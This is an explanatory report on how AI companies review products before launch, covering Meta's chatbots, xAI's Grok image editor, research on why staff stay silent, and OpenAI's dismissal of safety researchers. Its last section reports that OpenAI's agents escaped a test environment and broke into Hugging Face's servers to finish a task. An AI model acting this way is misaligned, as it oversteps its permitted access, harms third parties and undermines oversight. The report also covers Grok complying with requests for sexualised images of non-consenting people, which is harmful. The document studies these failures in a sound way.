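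He ordered Meta to stop under-18s in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations involving a minor. The second order is close to what Sinha and Davis had wanted two and a half years earlier. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that such orders may cover only harms that the evidence shows to be happening now, or "highly probable risks of harm". So the judge must have thought that the chatbots posed at least a serious risk. That finding is still much narrower than his ruling on the platforms, and it doesn't settle who at Meta decided what in 2024.

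The orders apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for carrying them out, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The company said it would appeal, and told the Associated Press that it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online" (*New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). Later in August, 51 attorneys general agreed to a proposed settlement with Meta in a separate case, but the California Attorney General said that case was also about harmful features of Instagram and Facebook.

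Meta had already changed the product by then. In October 2025 it announced that it would build parental controls for its AI characters. In January 2026, days before the filing became public, it stopped teenagers from using the characters until a new version was ready. The company told Engadget that the pause "reinforced our commitment" to parental controls. Zuckerberg had reportedly rejected such controls in 2024.

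In July 2026 Meta also said it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October it added parental supervision to its main AI app. Parents can see which topics their children have asked about, but not the conversations themselves, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). That protects a teenager's privacy, but a parent who sees only a topic may not be able to tell a question about dating from a romance with the chatbot.

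## Grok, 2025 and 2026: a launch with little review

Staff at Elon Musk's companies who worried about the chatbot Grok struggled to find out which team to tell, whereas the safety staff at Meta who opposed the romantic chatbots knew which executives they had to persuade. Musk's AI company, xAI, made Grok and built it into X, the social network he bought in 2022, when it was still called Twitter. Users can tag Grok in a public post, and it replies publicly.

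In December 2025, xAI let everyone on X use Grok to edit pictures, including photographs other people had posted. Users were soon asking it to put women in bikinis or undress them. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X offered the feature on 29 December, limited it to paying users on 9 January 2026, and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January.

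The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit and longtime critic of Musk, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the first 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center's researchers took a random sample of 20,000 images, used an AI program to class 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, and scaled this share up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made.

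That sample is easily large enough to estimate the total. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images (0.5% of 20,000), so chance alone could make it 20% too high or too low. Deciding what is sexualised, or how old somebody looks, probably adds more error than chance does. A count of pictures also can't show who consented. Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, cites an analysis suggesting that adult performers began the trend by asking Grok for pictures of themselves to use as advertising. Almost at once, users made the same requests about women who had never appeared to consent. The New York Times (2026) counted deliberately cautiously and still found 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

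### What people knew before December

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code around the model. It said the change was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Nine years earlier, Tay had stayed online for about as long on the same network and had also repeated what hostile users told it. If xAI's explanation is right, a small update could reach millions of people before anyone had properly tested it on the kind of post that is common on X.

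Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about Grok's safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Kim also claims that xAI put speed ahead of safety after the MechaHitler posts, according to Barrientos's *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns*. These are one side's allegations in an employment dispute.

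Outsiders had warned about the image tool itself. xAI released it in August 2025 as Grok Imagine, with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. Within two weeks, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and fourteen other groups asked the authorities to investigate. The tool was then part of a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs, according to the federation's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). Later, on X, users could start from almost any picture on the site and post the result under it.

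xAI's own staff had also seen the problem. One person who worked with the image generator told the Washington Post that requests to "undress" someone had been common since spring 2025, and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That June, a post on X about such requests got more than 27 million views. By December, nobody at either company needed a test to find out that Grok would undress people.

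### Inside xAI and X

*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, is the fullest account of the two companies. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he spent much of his time at xAI's offices, trying to make Grok more popular. In meeting after meeting, he promoted a new measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot, called "user active seconds".

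xAI had at first told many of the staff who train Grok to skip sexual material, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer it had dropped that rule, and it asked some staff to sign a waiver accepting that the work might traumatise them. It also released AI companions, including Ani, a flirtatious anime character. Ani's instructions told it to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another companion had instructions to "toss in a fun question" if the conversation stalled. A reviewer could hardly have reported Ani's jealousy as a fault, because somebody had written it in to keep people talking.

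For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens on similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI. It worked to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may never have had to consider edited images of people in bikinis. A few senior people were responsible for other risks, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the models' later training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. They have not said publicly that they left over the image editor, but their departures left xAI with even fewer people to check it.

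Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and in writing, that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff understood the network, but they had little or no control over what Grok posted there and found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. X finds most child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known ones, a method that can't detect pictures Grok has just made.

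The Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and people familiar with Musk's thinking. Its claims about the size of the safety team, the warnings and the confusion over whom to contact each come from only two people. Gold's sources at X and xAI gave CNN a similar account, though they may be some of the same people. The evidence for the waiver and the companions' instructions is stronger because the Post obtained copies of both.

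Neither company answered the Post's questions, and xAI sent CNN an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that it refused to make anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" sometimes produced something unexpected, which the company then fixed. His reply addressed only part of the complaint, since most of the pictures showed adults and his denial about naked images did not cover pictures of children in underwear.

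Musk also defended having no large safety department. After a former employee told The Verge, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that "Safety is a dead org at xAI", Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety". According to CryptoRank, he gave Tesla and SpaceX as examples of companies that make safe products without such a department. But in the experiment with teams of AI agents, naming one safety lead reliably helped, while making every programmer responsible for safety did not. A named lead would also have given X's staff someone to call. A separate department can still become a box-ticking exercise, as some of Meta's old reviews reportedly did.

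### Was it a failure of review?

In January, a group of state attorneys general wrote to xAI that Grok's ability to make intimate images without consent "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. If they are right, xAI intended Grok to have this ability, so internal review did not miss a flaw.

That is hardest to believe of the images of children. xAI's written policy banned the sexualisation of children, and Musk warned that users who made illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. By the company's own standard, the editor should not have launched in that state, and a reviewer with the power to block it could have said so without arguing about values. Still, somebody had made choices that increased the risk. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reported that Virginia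 later pointed out in a lawsuit that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that, under those instructions, words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was under age.

The attorneys general have a better case on pictures of adults. xAI's policy prohibited showing real people "in a pornographic manner", but someone could think that a bikini is not pornographic. As the trend spread, Musk reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. One of Gold's sources said that Musk had been "really unhappy" about the restrictions on Grok Imagine in a meeting a few weeks earlier. In January X blocked Grok from making sexualised images in public posts, but it limited its further restrictions to places "where such content is illegal", and the Post found that Americans could still make such images in the separate Grok app. Musk seems to have found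 these pictures funny, and acceptable where the law allowed them.

X's slow response fits this reading. It took 11 days to restrict the editor to paying users and another five to add the technical limits, whereas Google withdrew its satellite-image tool after a day and Meta removed its tagging function after three. X's small safety staff may not fully explain the delay, because switching a feature off takes very few people. Google, for example, had stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people while it worked on a fix.

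There is a serious argument for Musk's position. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can certainly build a guardrail that looks for children in a picture and makes the AI more careful, but that guardrails slow the product down, need more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Someone who wants to see a swimsuit on a photo of themselves can reasonably complain if the tool refuses. That is a reason to accept guardrails that sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, but not to let strangers edit each other's photos by default.

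Several of the four explanations apply at once. X's staff spoke up, but the launch went ahead. The person with the most power apparently did not think the images of adults were wrong. He did say publicly that the images of children were wrong, and the most likely reason nobody insisted on a fix is that the few people who could have were leaving, overloaded or at the wrong company.

### When an outcry brings users

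Grok's popularity grew during the scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the market-research firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December. *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, by Dodds, reports that Grok rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps to sixth in the United States by early February. Musk boasted that it was reaching first place "in one country after another".

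These figures don't prove that people came to Grok to undress strangers in photos. Some were surely curious after weeks of headlines, and Musk was promoting a new model at the same time. Download counts also don't show how many people were still using the app in March. But Musk had wanted more people to use Grok, and by that measure the launch partly succeeded.

This changes the calculation from the Bard case, in which a company weighed the cost of delay against a lower chance of a public failure that would cost it F. There, F was assumed to be positive. Suppose instead that an outcry costs a company $60 million in lawyers and lost advertising but brings in new users worth $100 million, so that F is −$40 million. Reviewers then report that launching now has a 90% chance of causing an outcry, against 20% if the company spends three months on safeguards. Waiting would cut the chance of an outcry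 by 70 percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.7 × $40 million, or $28 million, on top of the cost of the delay.

In this example the reviewers have done excellent work, and every improvement in their evidence strengthens the case for launching. More testers, a hotline or a braver safety team would not change the decision. For waiting to be worthwhile, somebody outside the company has to make the outcry cost the company more. A 10% chance of a $400 million fine would bring F back to zero, and a larger expected fine would let the reviewers' warnings influence the decision again.

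Someone inside the company could still refuse to launch a product because it would be wrong, however much it earned. But if the decision-maker doesn't share the outsiders' standard, reviewers can only appeal to one the decision-maker accepts, such as the law. An appeal to the law might have worked with Musk, since he repeatedly said in public that legality was Grok's limit.

French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report linked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). None of this shows that he wanted an outcry, since growth after a scandal would be expected whether or not anyone had planned it.

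### The test that reporters ran

After X announced its January restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tried Grok on fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and often said the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, a Reuters article reposted by LexisNexis, describes one exchange in which a reporter told Grok that a shy colleague had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent. Grok made two pictures of him in a small bikini, covered in oil.

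At the end of January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%, down from 82%. A difference at least that large would appear about one time in ten if nothing had changed, and Reuters did not claim an improvement. Only seven of Grok's replies to the reporters included a statement that the request was inappropriate. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request.

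The reporters used plain English and announced their bad intentions, so "adversarial hacking" cannot explain these results. The rivals' refusals also show that the critics' standard was achievable and that others in the industry accepted it.

xAI could have run the same test before launch, with a few willing employees, in an afternoon. Testing for images of children is harder. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS that American law has no exception for researchers who produce illegal images while testing a model, so testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". But Adler's guardrail only has to notice that a photograph contains a child, and a team can check that on ordinary family pictures.

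### The investigations in late 2026

The company, now owned by SpaceX and called SpaceX Super Intelligence, still blames its users. In July 2026 it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). In November it said that such people had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten them (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Some of those people may well have worked hard to get around the safeguards, but Reuters' reporters had not needed to.

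That statement was a reply to Virginia and Oregon, which sued on 23 November, accusing the company of misleading consumers about its safeguards. The lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they should not count as separate confirmation of what the Post's sources said. The possible penalties are hard to estimate because no court has decided what counts as a violation. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon's law allows up to $25,000, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

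Minnesota went further and banned tools that undress people in pictures. xAI asked a federal judge to block the law, which took effect on 1 August, but he refused. He noted that the company did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, as Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January. It has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October. As of that update, it had not issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which could change the sign of F.

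The European Union's case bears most directly on review before launch. Under its Digital Services Act, a very large platform must assess the risks of any new function that could seriously change its risk profile, and send the assessment to the European Commission before releasing the function. In January 2026, the Commission announced that it would examine whether X had done this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle, who treated the case as still open in early December, read X's three annual risk reports under the same law. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of them, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

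## What research on dissent says about staff who see a problem

Someone inside each company foresaw problems before Google launched Bard, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, Meta released its AI companions and xAI let people on X edit each other's photographs. Some of them said so plainly, and others only hinted. More people may have seen problems and said nothing, but such silence isn't recorded, so most of what is known about it comes from research in psychology and management.

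Researchers who study dissent have asked why employees who see a fault keep quiet, and why managers disregard those who speak up. Even if every employee who saw a fault reported it, managers could disregard the reports and launch the product anyway.

### Why people keep quiet

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from fields such as consulting, finance and advertising, all of whom were taking part-time business degrees. Thirty-four of the 40 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, according to Psych Safety's *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. The subject they most often avoided was a colleague's or boss's competence. They had held their jobs for four years on average, according to Institute for PR's *Employee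 Silence and Upward Communication*, so they weren't newcomers.

In research on employee silence by Frances Milliken and Elizabeth Morrison of NYU Stern, fear of punishment was only the fourth most common reason employees gave for not speaking up, at 22.5%. More of them worried about looking like a complainer (30%) or spoiling a relationship (27.5%), or thought it would be pointless (25%). One told the interviewers that speaking up "was unlikely to change anything".

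The 85% comes from only 40 people, so by chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 93%. It also counts anyone who had held back even once, and ambitious business students in one city may not resemble software testers. A larger survey is consistent with the finding, though. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a poll of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

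Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs behind this reluctance. They began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to check whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs, and then built questionnaires to measure five of them:

- Criticising a piece of work insults whoever made it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
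- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- People who speak up damage their careers.

People who held these beliefs about speaking up more strongly kept quiet more often, even after accounting for other known causes of silence. Many had never tested the beliefs on their current boss. They weren't necessarily afraid, either. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes a line saying that speaking up can seem risky simply "because it seems wrong or out of place". The evidence is mostly self-reported, so it can't show how much less often people would keep quiet without these beliefs.

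The rule about solid data matters most for product launches. OpenAI's testers had no number to support their unease about GPT-4o, and Roger Boisjoly had none to support his about the Challenger launch. When a review accepts only measurements, the rule that employees privately follow becomes company policy, and the review excludes concerns about faults that nobody has learned to measure.

Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. In all three, people who felt they had little power withheld more information, according to NYU Stern's summary. A boss who seemed open to hearing bad news reduced the effect.

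### Psychological safety

What these employees lacked is usually called psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with each other, such as admitting a mistake or asking a stupid question. Amy Edmondson made the term famous with *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She surveyed 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer and found that teams that felt safer asked for more help, discussed errors more and were rated as performing better by people outside the team.

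Her earlier study of eight hospital units is more useful to anyone reading a launch report. She expected the best-run units to make the fewest drug errors, but they had the highest recorded rates, and rates differed about tenfold between units. A second researcher, who did not know these results, then observed the units and found that nurses talked about errors freely in some and hid them in others. The best-run units were probably recording more of their errors rather than making more. Eight units are too few to prove this, but an empty list of objections to a launch may likewise mean that staff are hiding their concerns, so it gives executives little reason for comfort.

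In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and confirmed that teams with more psychological safety share more information and learn more. *Psychological Safety Comes of Age* (2023), by Edmondson and Derrick Bransby, reviewed 185 papers. The association is therefore about as well established as anything in this field. Causation is less certain, because most of the studies are surveys and a team that is already doing well has less reason to be afraid.

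People may also need more than safety to speak up. Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and found that speaking up and staying silent are not simple opposites. Feeling safe was associated mainly with less silence, while believing that speaking up would have some effect was associated with doing it more. A hotline or a promise of no retaliation addresses fear, but not the belief that speaking up is pointless, which a quarter of Milliken's interviewees held.

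### When everyone thinks the others approve

People also keep quiet because they mistake each other's silence for agreement. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject something but wrongly think the others accept it.

Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller documented this among Princeton students in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). They asked students how comfortable they were with drinking habits on campus, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and the average student's at about 7. The two figures would roughly match if students had judged both accurately, because they belonged to the group they were rating.

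James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005) surveyed outside directors at 228 American companies and found that directors of struggling firms underestimated how many colleagues shared their doubts about the strategy. The more they underestimated this, the less likely they were to raise their doubts, and the more likely the company was to keep its strategy.

The best evidence that correcting people's misjudgments of others' views changes their behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott questioned 500 young married men in Riyadh. Most privately supported women's right to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half the true figure, and 32% of that half signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. A 2022 review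 by Bursztyn and David Yang found misjudgments of other people's views in nearly every setting researchers had examined.

This explanation fits Meta's chatbot rulebook much better than the launches at OpenAI and Google. Each person who approved the rulebook could have thought that only they found the passage about children disturbing, though no published evidence shows that any of them did find it disturbing. An anonymous vote before the meeting would have been an easy way to find out. At OpenAI, the Model Behavior team had a Slack channel about sycophancy, so its members knew that others were worried, and thousands of Google employees could read the note against Bard.

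### Why managers don't listen

Persuading more staff to report problems has limited value if their reports rarely lead to fixes. Suppose testers have an 80% chance of noticing a fault, a 50% chance of reporting it if they notice it, and a 25% chance of getting it fixed if they report it. The company then fixes the fault 10% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). Persuading every tester who notices it to report it would raise that to only 20%. Testers also see that most reports don't lead to a fix, so the 50% reporting rate will probably fall after a few months.

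In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris compared how managers respond to employees who challenge the way things are done and to those who speak up to support or improve it. Across three studies, in the field and in the laboratory, managers saw the challengers as worse performers, less loyal and more threatening, and were less willing to back their ideas. The experiments varied only what the employee said, so their results can't be explained by poor workers complaining more, as the field data alone could be.

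A 2017 meta-analysis by Melissa Chamberlin, Daniel Newton and Jeffery LePine found a similar split. Employees who suggested improvements tended to get better ratings, and those who warned of harm tended to get worse ones. Pre-launch reviewers have to warn of harm because that is their job. At best, they can propose a fix along with the warning, which is possible when a filter is missing but not when they object to the whole product.

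Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel found in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014) that managers who doubted their ability to do the job asked for less input and thought less of employees who offered it. A head of product who is behind a rival and facing a deadline is likely to have such doubts.

### Bad news on its way up

Often the person who decides never hears the warning in its original form. In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave the name "mum effect" to people's reluctance to deliver bad news. In their experiments, people passed on good news to a stranger more readily and more fully than bad news, even though the bad news wasn't their fault.

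Researchers who study software projects have found the same reluctance in status reports, the regular summaries executives use to judge whether a project is on course. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace (2007) surveyed 56 experienced project managers and estimated that they slant about 60% of their reports. The slant was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. The estimate relies on a small group's descriptions of their own habits, and they may have understated how much they slant their reports.

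Small distortions add up as a report passes through several levels of management. If each of four managers has a 70% chance of passing on a "do not launch" recommendation without softening it, the executive has a 24% chance of seeing the original recommendation (0.7^4). This can happen without any of the managers lying. One can change "dangerous" to "concerning", and the next can move the concern to an appendix. The reviewers who recommended blocking Bard say something similar happened to their evaluation in a single step.

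Even when bad news reaches decision-makers undiluted, they may carry on with the project, which Keil and his colleagues call the "deaf effect." In a role-playing experiment that Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson published in 2006, participants had to decide whether to go ahead with a software system after hearing that it had serious problems. They were more likely to listen when the person reporting the problems seemed credible and had the job of doing so. Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur (2016) later found that decision-makers took an auditor's warning more seriously when they saw the auditor as a partner rather than an opponent.

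Most of these studies are experiments in which people read a short scenario and nothing real depends on their answer, so they are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. They suggest that a product team at an AI company is more likely to listen to safety staff it is on good terms with, but that a reviewer who values those good terms has more to lose by objecting.

Executives aren't always wrong to be deaf, because a company that stopped for every objection would release nothing.

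### An ally, or a real dissenter

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s are the classic evidence of how hard it is to dissent alone. He asked groups of male college students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a question people working alone almost never got wrong. All but one member of each group were actors, who gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. In the main series, the 123 real participants went along with the actors about 37% of the time on those rounds. About a quarter of them never did.

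When Asch had one actor give the right answer, participants made only a quarter as many mistakes. An actor who broke with the majority by giving an even worse answer helped nearly as much, so most of the benefit came from the break in unanimity rather than from hearing the right answer. In another version, the ally joined the majority halfway through, and participants began to conform about as much as people who had never had an ally. Mistakes rose less when the ally made an excuse and left the room.

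Later research supports the basic result. In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 such experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity was common, though it had declined in the United States since Asch's experiments. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 students in Switzerland and reported in 2023 that a third of the answers were wrong. Paying students for correct answers reduced this only to a quarter.

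Participants in Asch's groups couldn't fire each other, and they could all see the right answer. Launch decisions have no such visible answer, and some colleagues can fire others, so dissent should be harder at work. An employee with a worry should still find one colleague who shares it before the meeting. The research also gives a reason to take notice when safety staff leave one after another, as three did at xAI just before the picture editor launched, because each may have been a colleague's ally.

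Many companies try to produce disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they think of it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups with a member who really held a minority view to groups with a member playing one of three versions of the devil's advocate. The real dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any version of the devil's advocate did. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even prompt people to think of new arguments for what they already believed. People may feel they have considered the other side after hearing the devil's advocate.

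Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) found a weaker version of this result with about 200 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed looked at the evidence in a more balanced way. A devil's advocate also helped, though less, at least in getting people to read the other side's evidence. These experiments all used short tasks among people who would never meet again, and nobody has compared real disagreement with a devil's advocate in actual launch decisions.

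The objection applies only partly to a red team, because a red team produces evidence as well as arguments. If a tester makes a picture of a burning Capitol in Google Earth, it shows what the tool can do, whether or not the tester thinks the tool is a bad idea. For objections that no test can settle, such as whether a stranger should be able to use someone's face, Nemeth's result suggests asking people who actually object, whom Meta could have found at an actors' union.

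### Imagining that the launch has failed

The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), is meant to make criticism part of the job. Before the launch, the leader tells the team to imagine that the product has failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has them all, and the team looks for ways to improve the plan.

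A premortem, in which staff imagine that the launch has failed and write down why, deals with several causes of silence. People write before they hear anyone else, so there is no majority to follow. The leader has already declared the failure, so nobody has to look disloyal by predicting it. And because the failure is imagined, nobody needs data to show that it will happen.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but they counted how many reasons people produced and did not check whether the reasons were correct. People produced more reasons when they were told that the outcome was certain, and it made little difference whether they imagined it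 in the past or the future.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010, asking 178 people to judge a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways, such as listing its pros and cons. Lowering confidence is useful if people start out too confident, but it doesn't show that they found the faults that would have mattered.

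A premortem on Galactica would almost certainly have raised the problem that it invents references, since the team says it knew that criticism was coming. A premortem takes an hour, so even weak evidence is enough to justify trying one. But it only brings out warnings, and somebody still has to act on them, so it would have added little in the case of Meta's companions, where Nick Clegg had already predicted a backlash and named the reason.

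### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, broke nearly all of the unspoken rules. In late 2023 he began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time, though he didn't work on it. The product had been public since that March under another name and used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. Jones concluded that people could get around its safeguards and reported this to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI.

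He says OpenAI did not answer. In December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete it, and he did. In January 2024, after fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift spread on X, he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board.

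Jones's complaint had two parts, and the companies responded mainly to the first, a technique he said bypassed their safety systems. OpenAI and Microsoft both said they had investigated the technique and that it did not. No outsider has settled that question. The second part concerned images the tool produced without the technique. Jones said the prompt "car accident" alone produced a picture of a woman kneeling in front of a car in her underwear. CNBC's reporters saw other pictures, including teenagers with assault rifles and, in response to "pro-choice", demons. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer or, failing that, to warn users and stop rating the app as suitable for everyone.

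Microsoft said it had strong internal channels for such reports, appreciated Jones's testing, and had arranged for him to meet the product's leaders and its Office of Responsible AI. Jones told CNBC that people on the team had said they received more than 1,000 pieces of feedback a day and had the resources to deal with only the worst. Two days after publishing the story, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the phrases he had complained about, such as "pro choice", but that "car accident" still worked.

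The blocking shows that some response was possible within days, though it doesn't prove that Jones was right about everything, and banning a phrase is a crude fix that also stops harmless requests. Jones had pictures as solid evidence, so missing data does not explain the three-month wait. The deaf effect fits better, because he was reporting on another team's product when that wasn't his job, and after the open letter he must have looked like an opponent. Some managers would also say, fairly, that an engineer who has tried a tool at home doesn't know what else is on the list of 1,000.

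### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) explains that the firings followed an incident that summer, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the break-in. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

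OpenAI said the three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

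The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says she heard the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three explain that the company had once given Wang access to that inbox for recruiting. She had asked the IT staff to remove the access, but they had not, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

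Later reports added detail to the company's side. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says OpenAI suspected that the three researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with him used disappearing messages. One would expect a leaker to use these, but also a security-minded researcher discussing a sensitive investigation, and messages that have been deleted can't show which it was.

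A company does need to protect its designs, and someone at OpenAI had leaked information. On 1 September, The Information reported on a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. The three say they were not the source and that the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. OpenAI has not published which rules they broke, and they have not published their messages, so outsiders can't decide between the two accounts. One fair test would be whether OpenAI had also fired people who were equally careless with information unrelated to safety.

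The dismissals affect other staff in the same way whoever is right, because staff can't see the evidence either. They know that three people who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs without a public explanation, and the research on silence suggests they will guess cautiously about what is allowed. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. This seems the most useful request in the letter, because a published rule would also help OpenAI if its account is true.

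They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. It did not, and in November the company announced agreements for METR and three other groups to work as embedded assessors.

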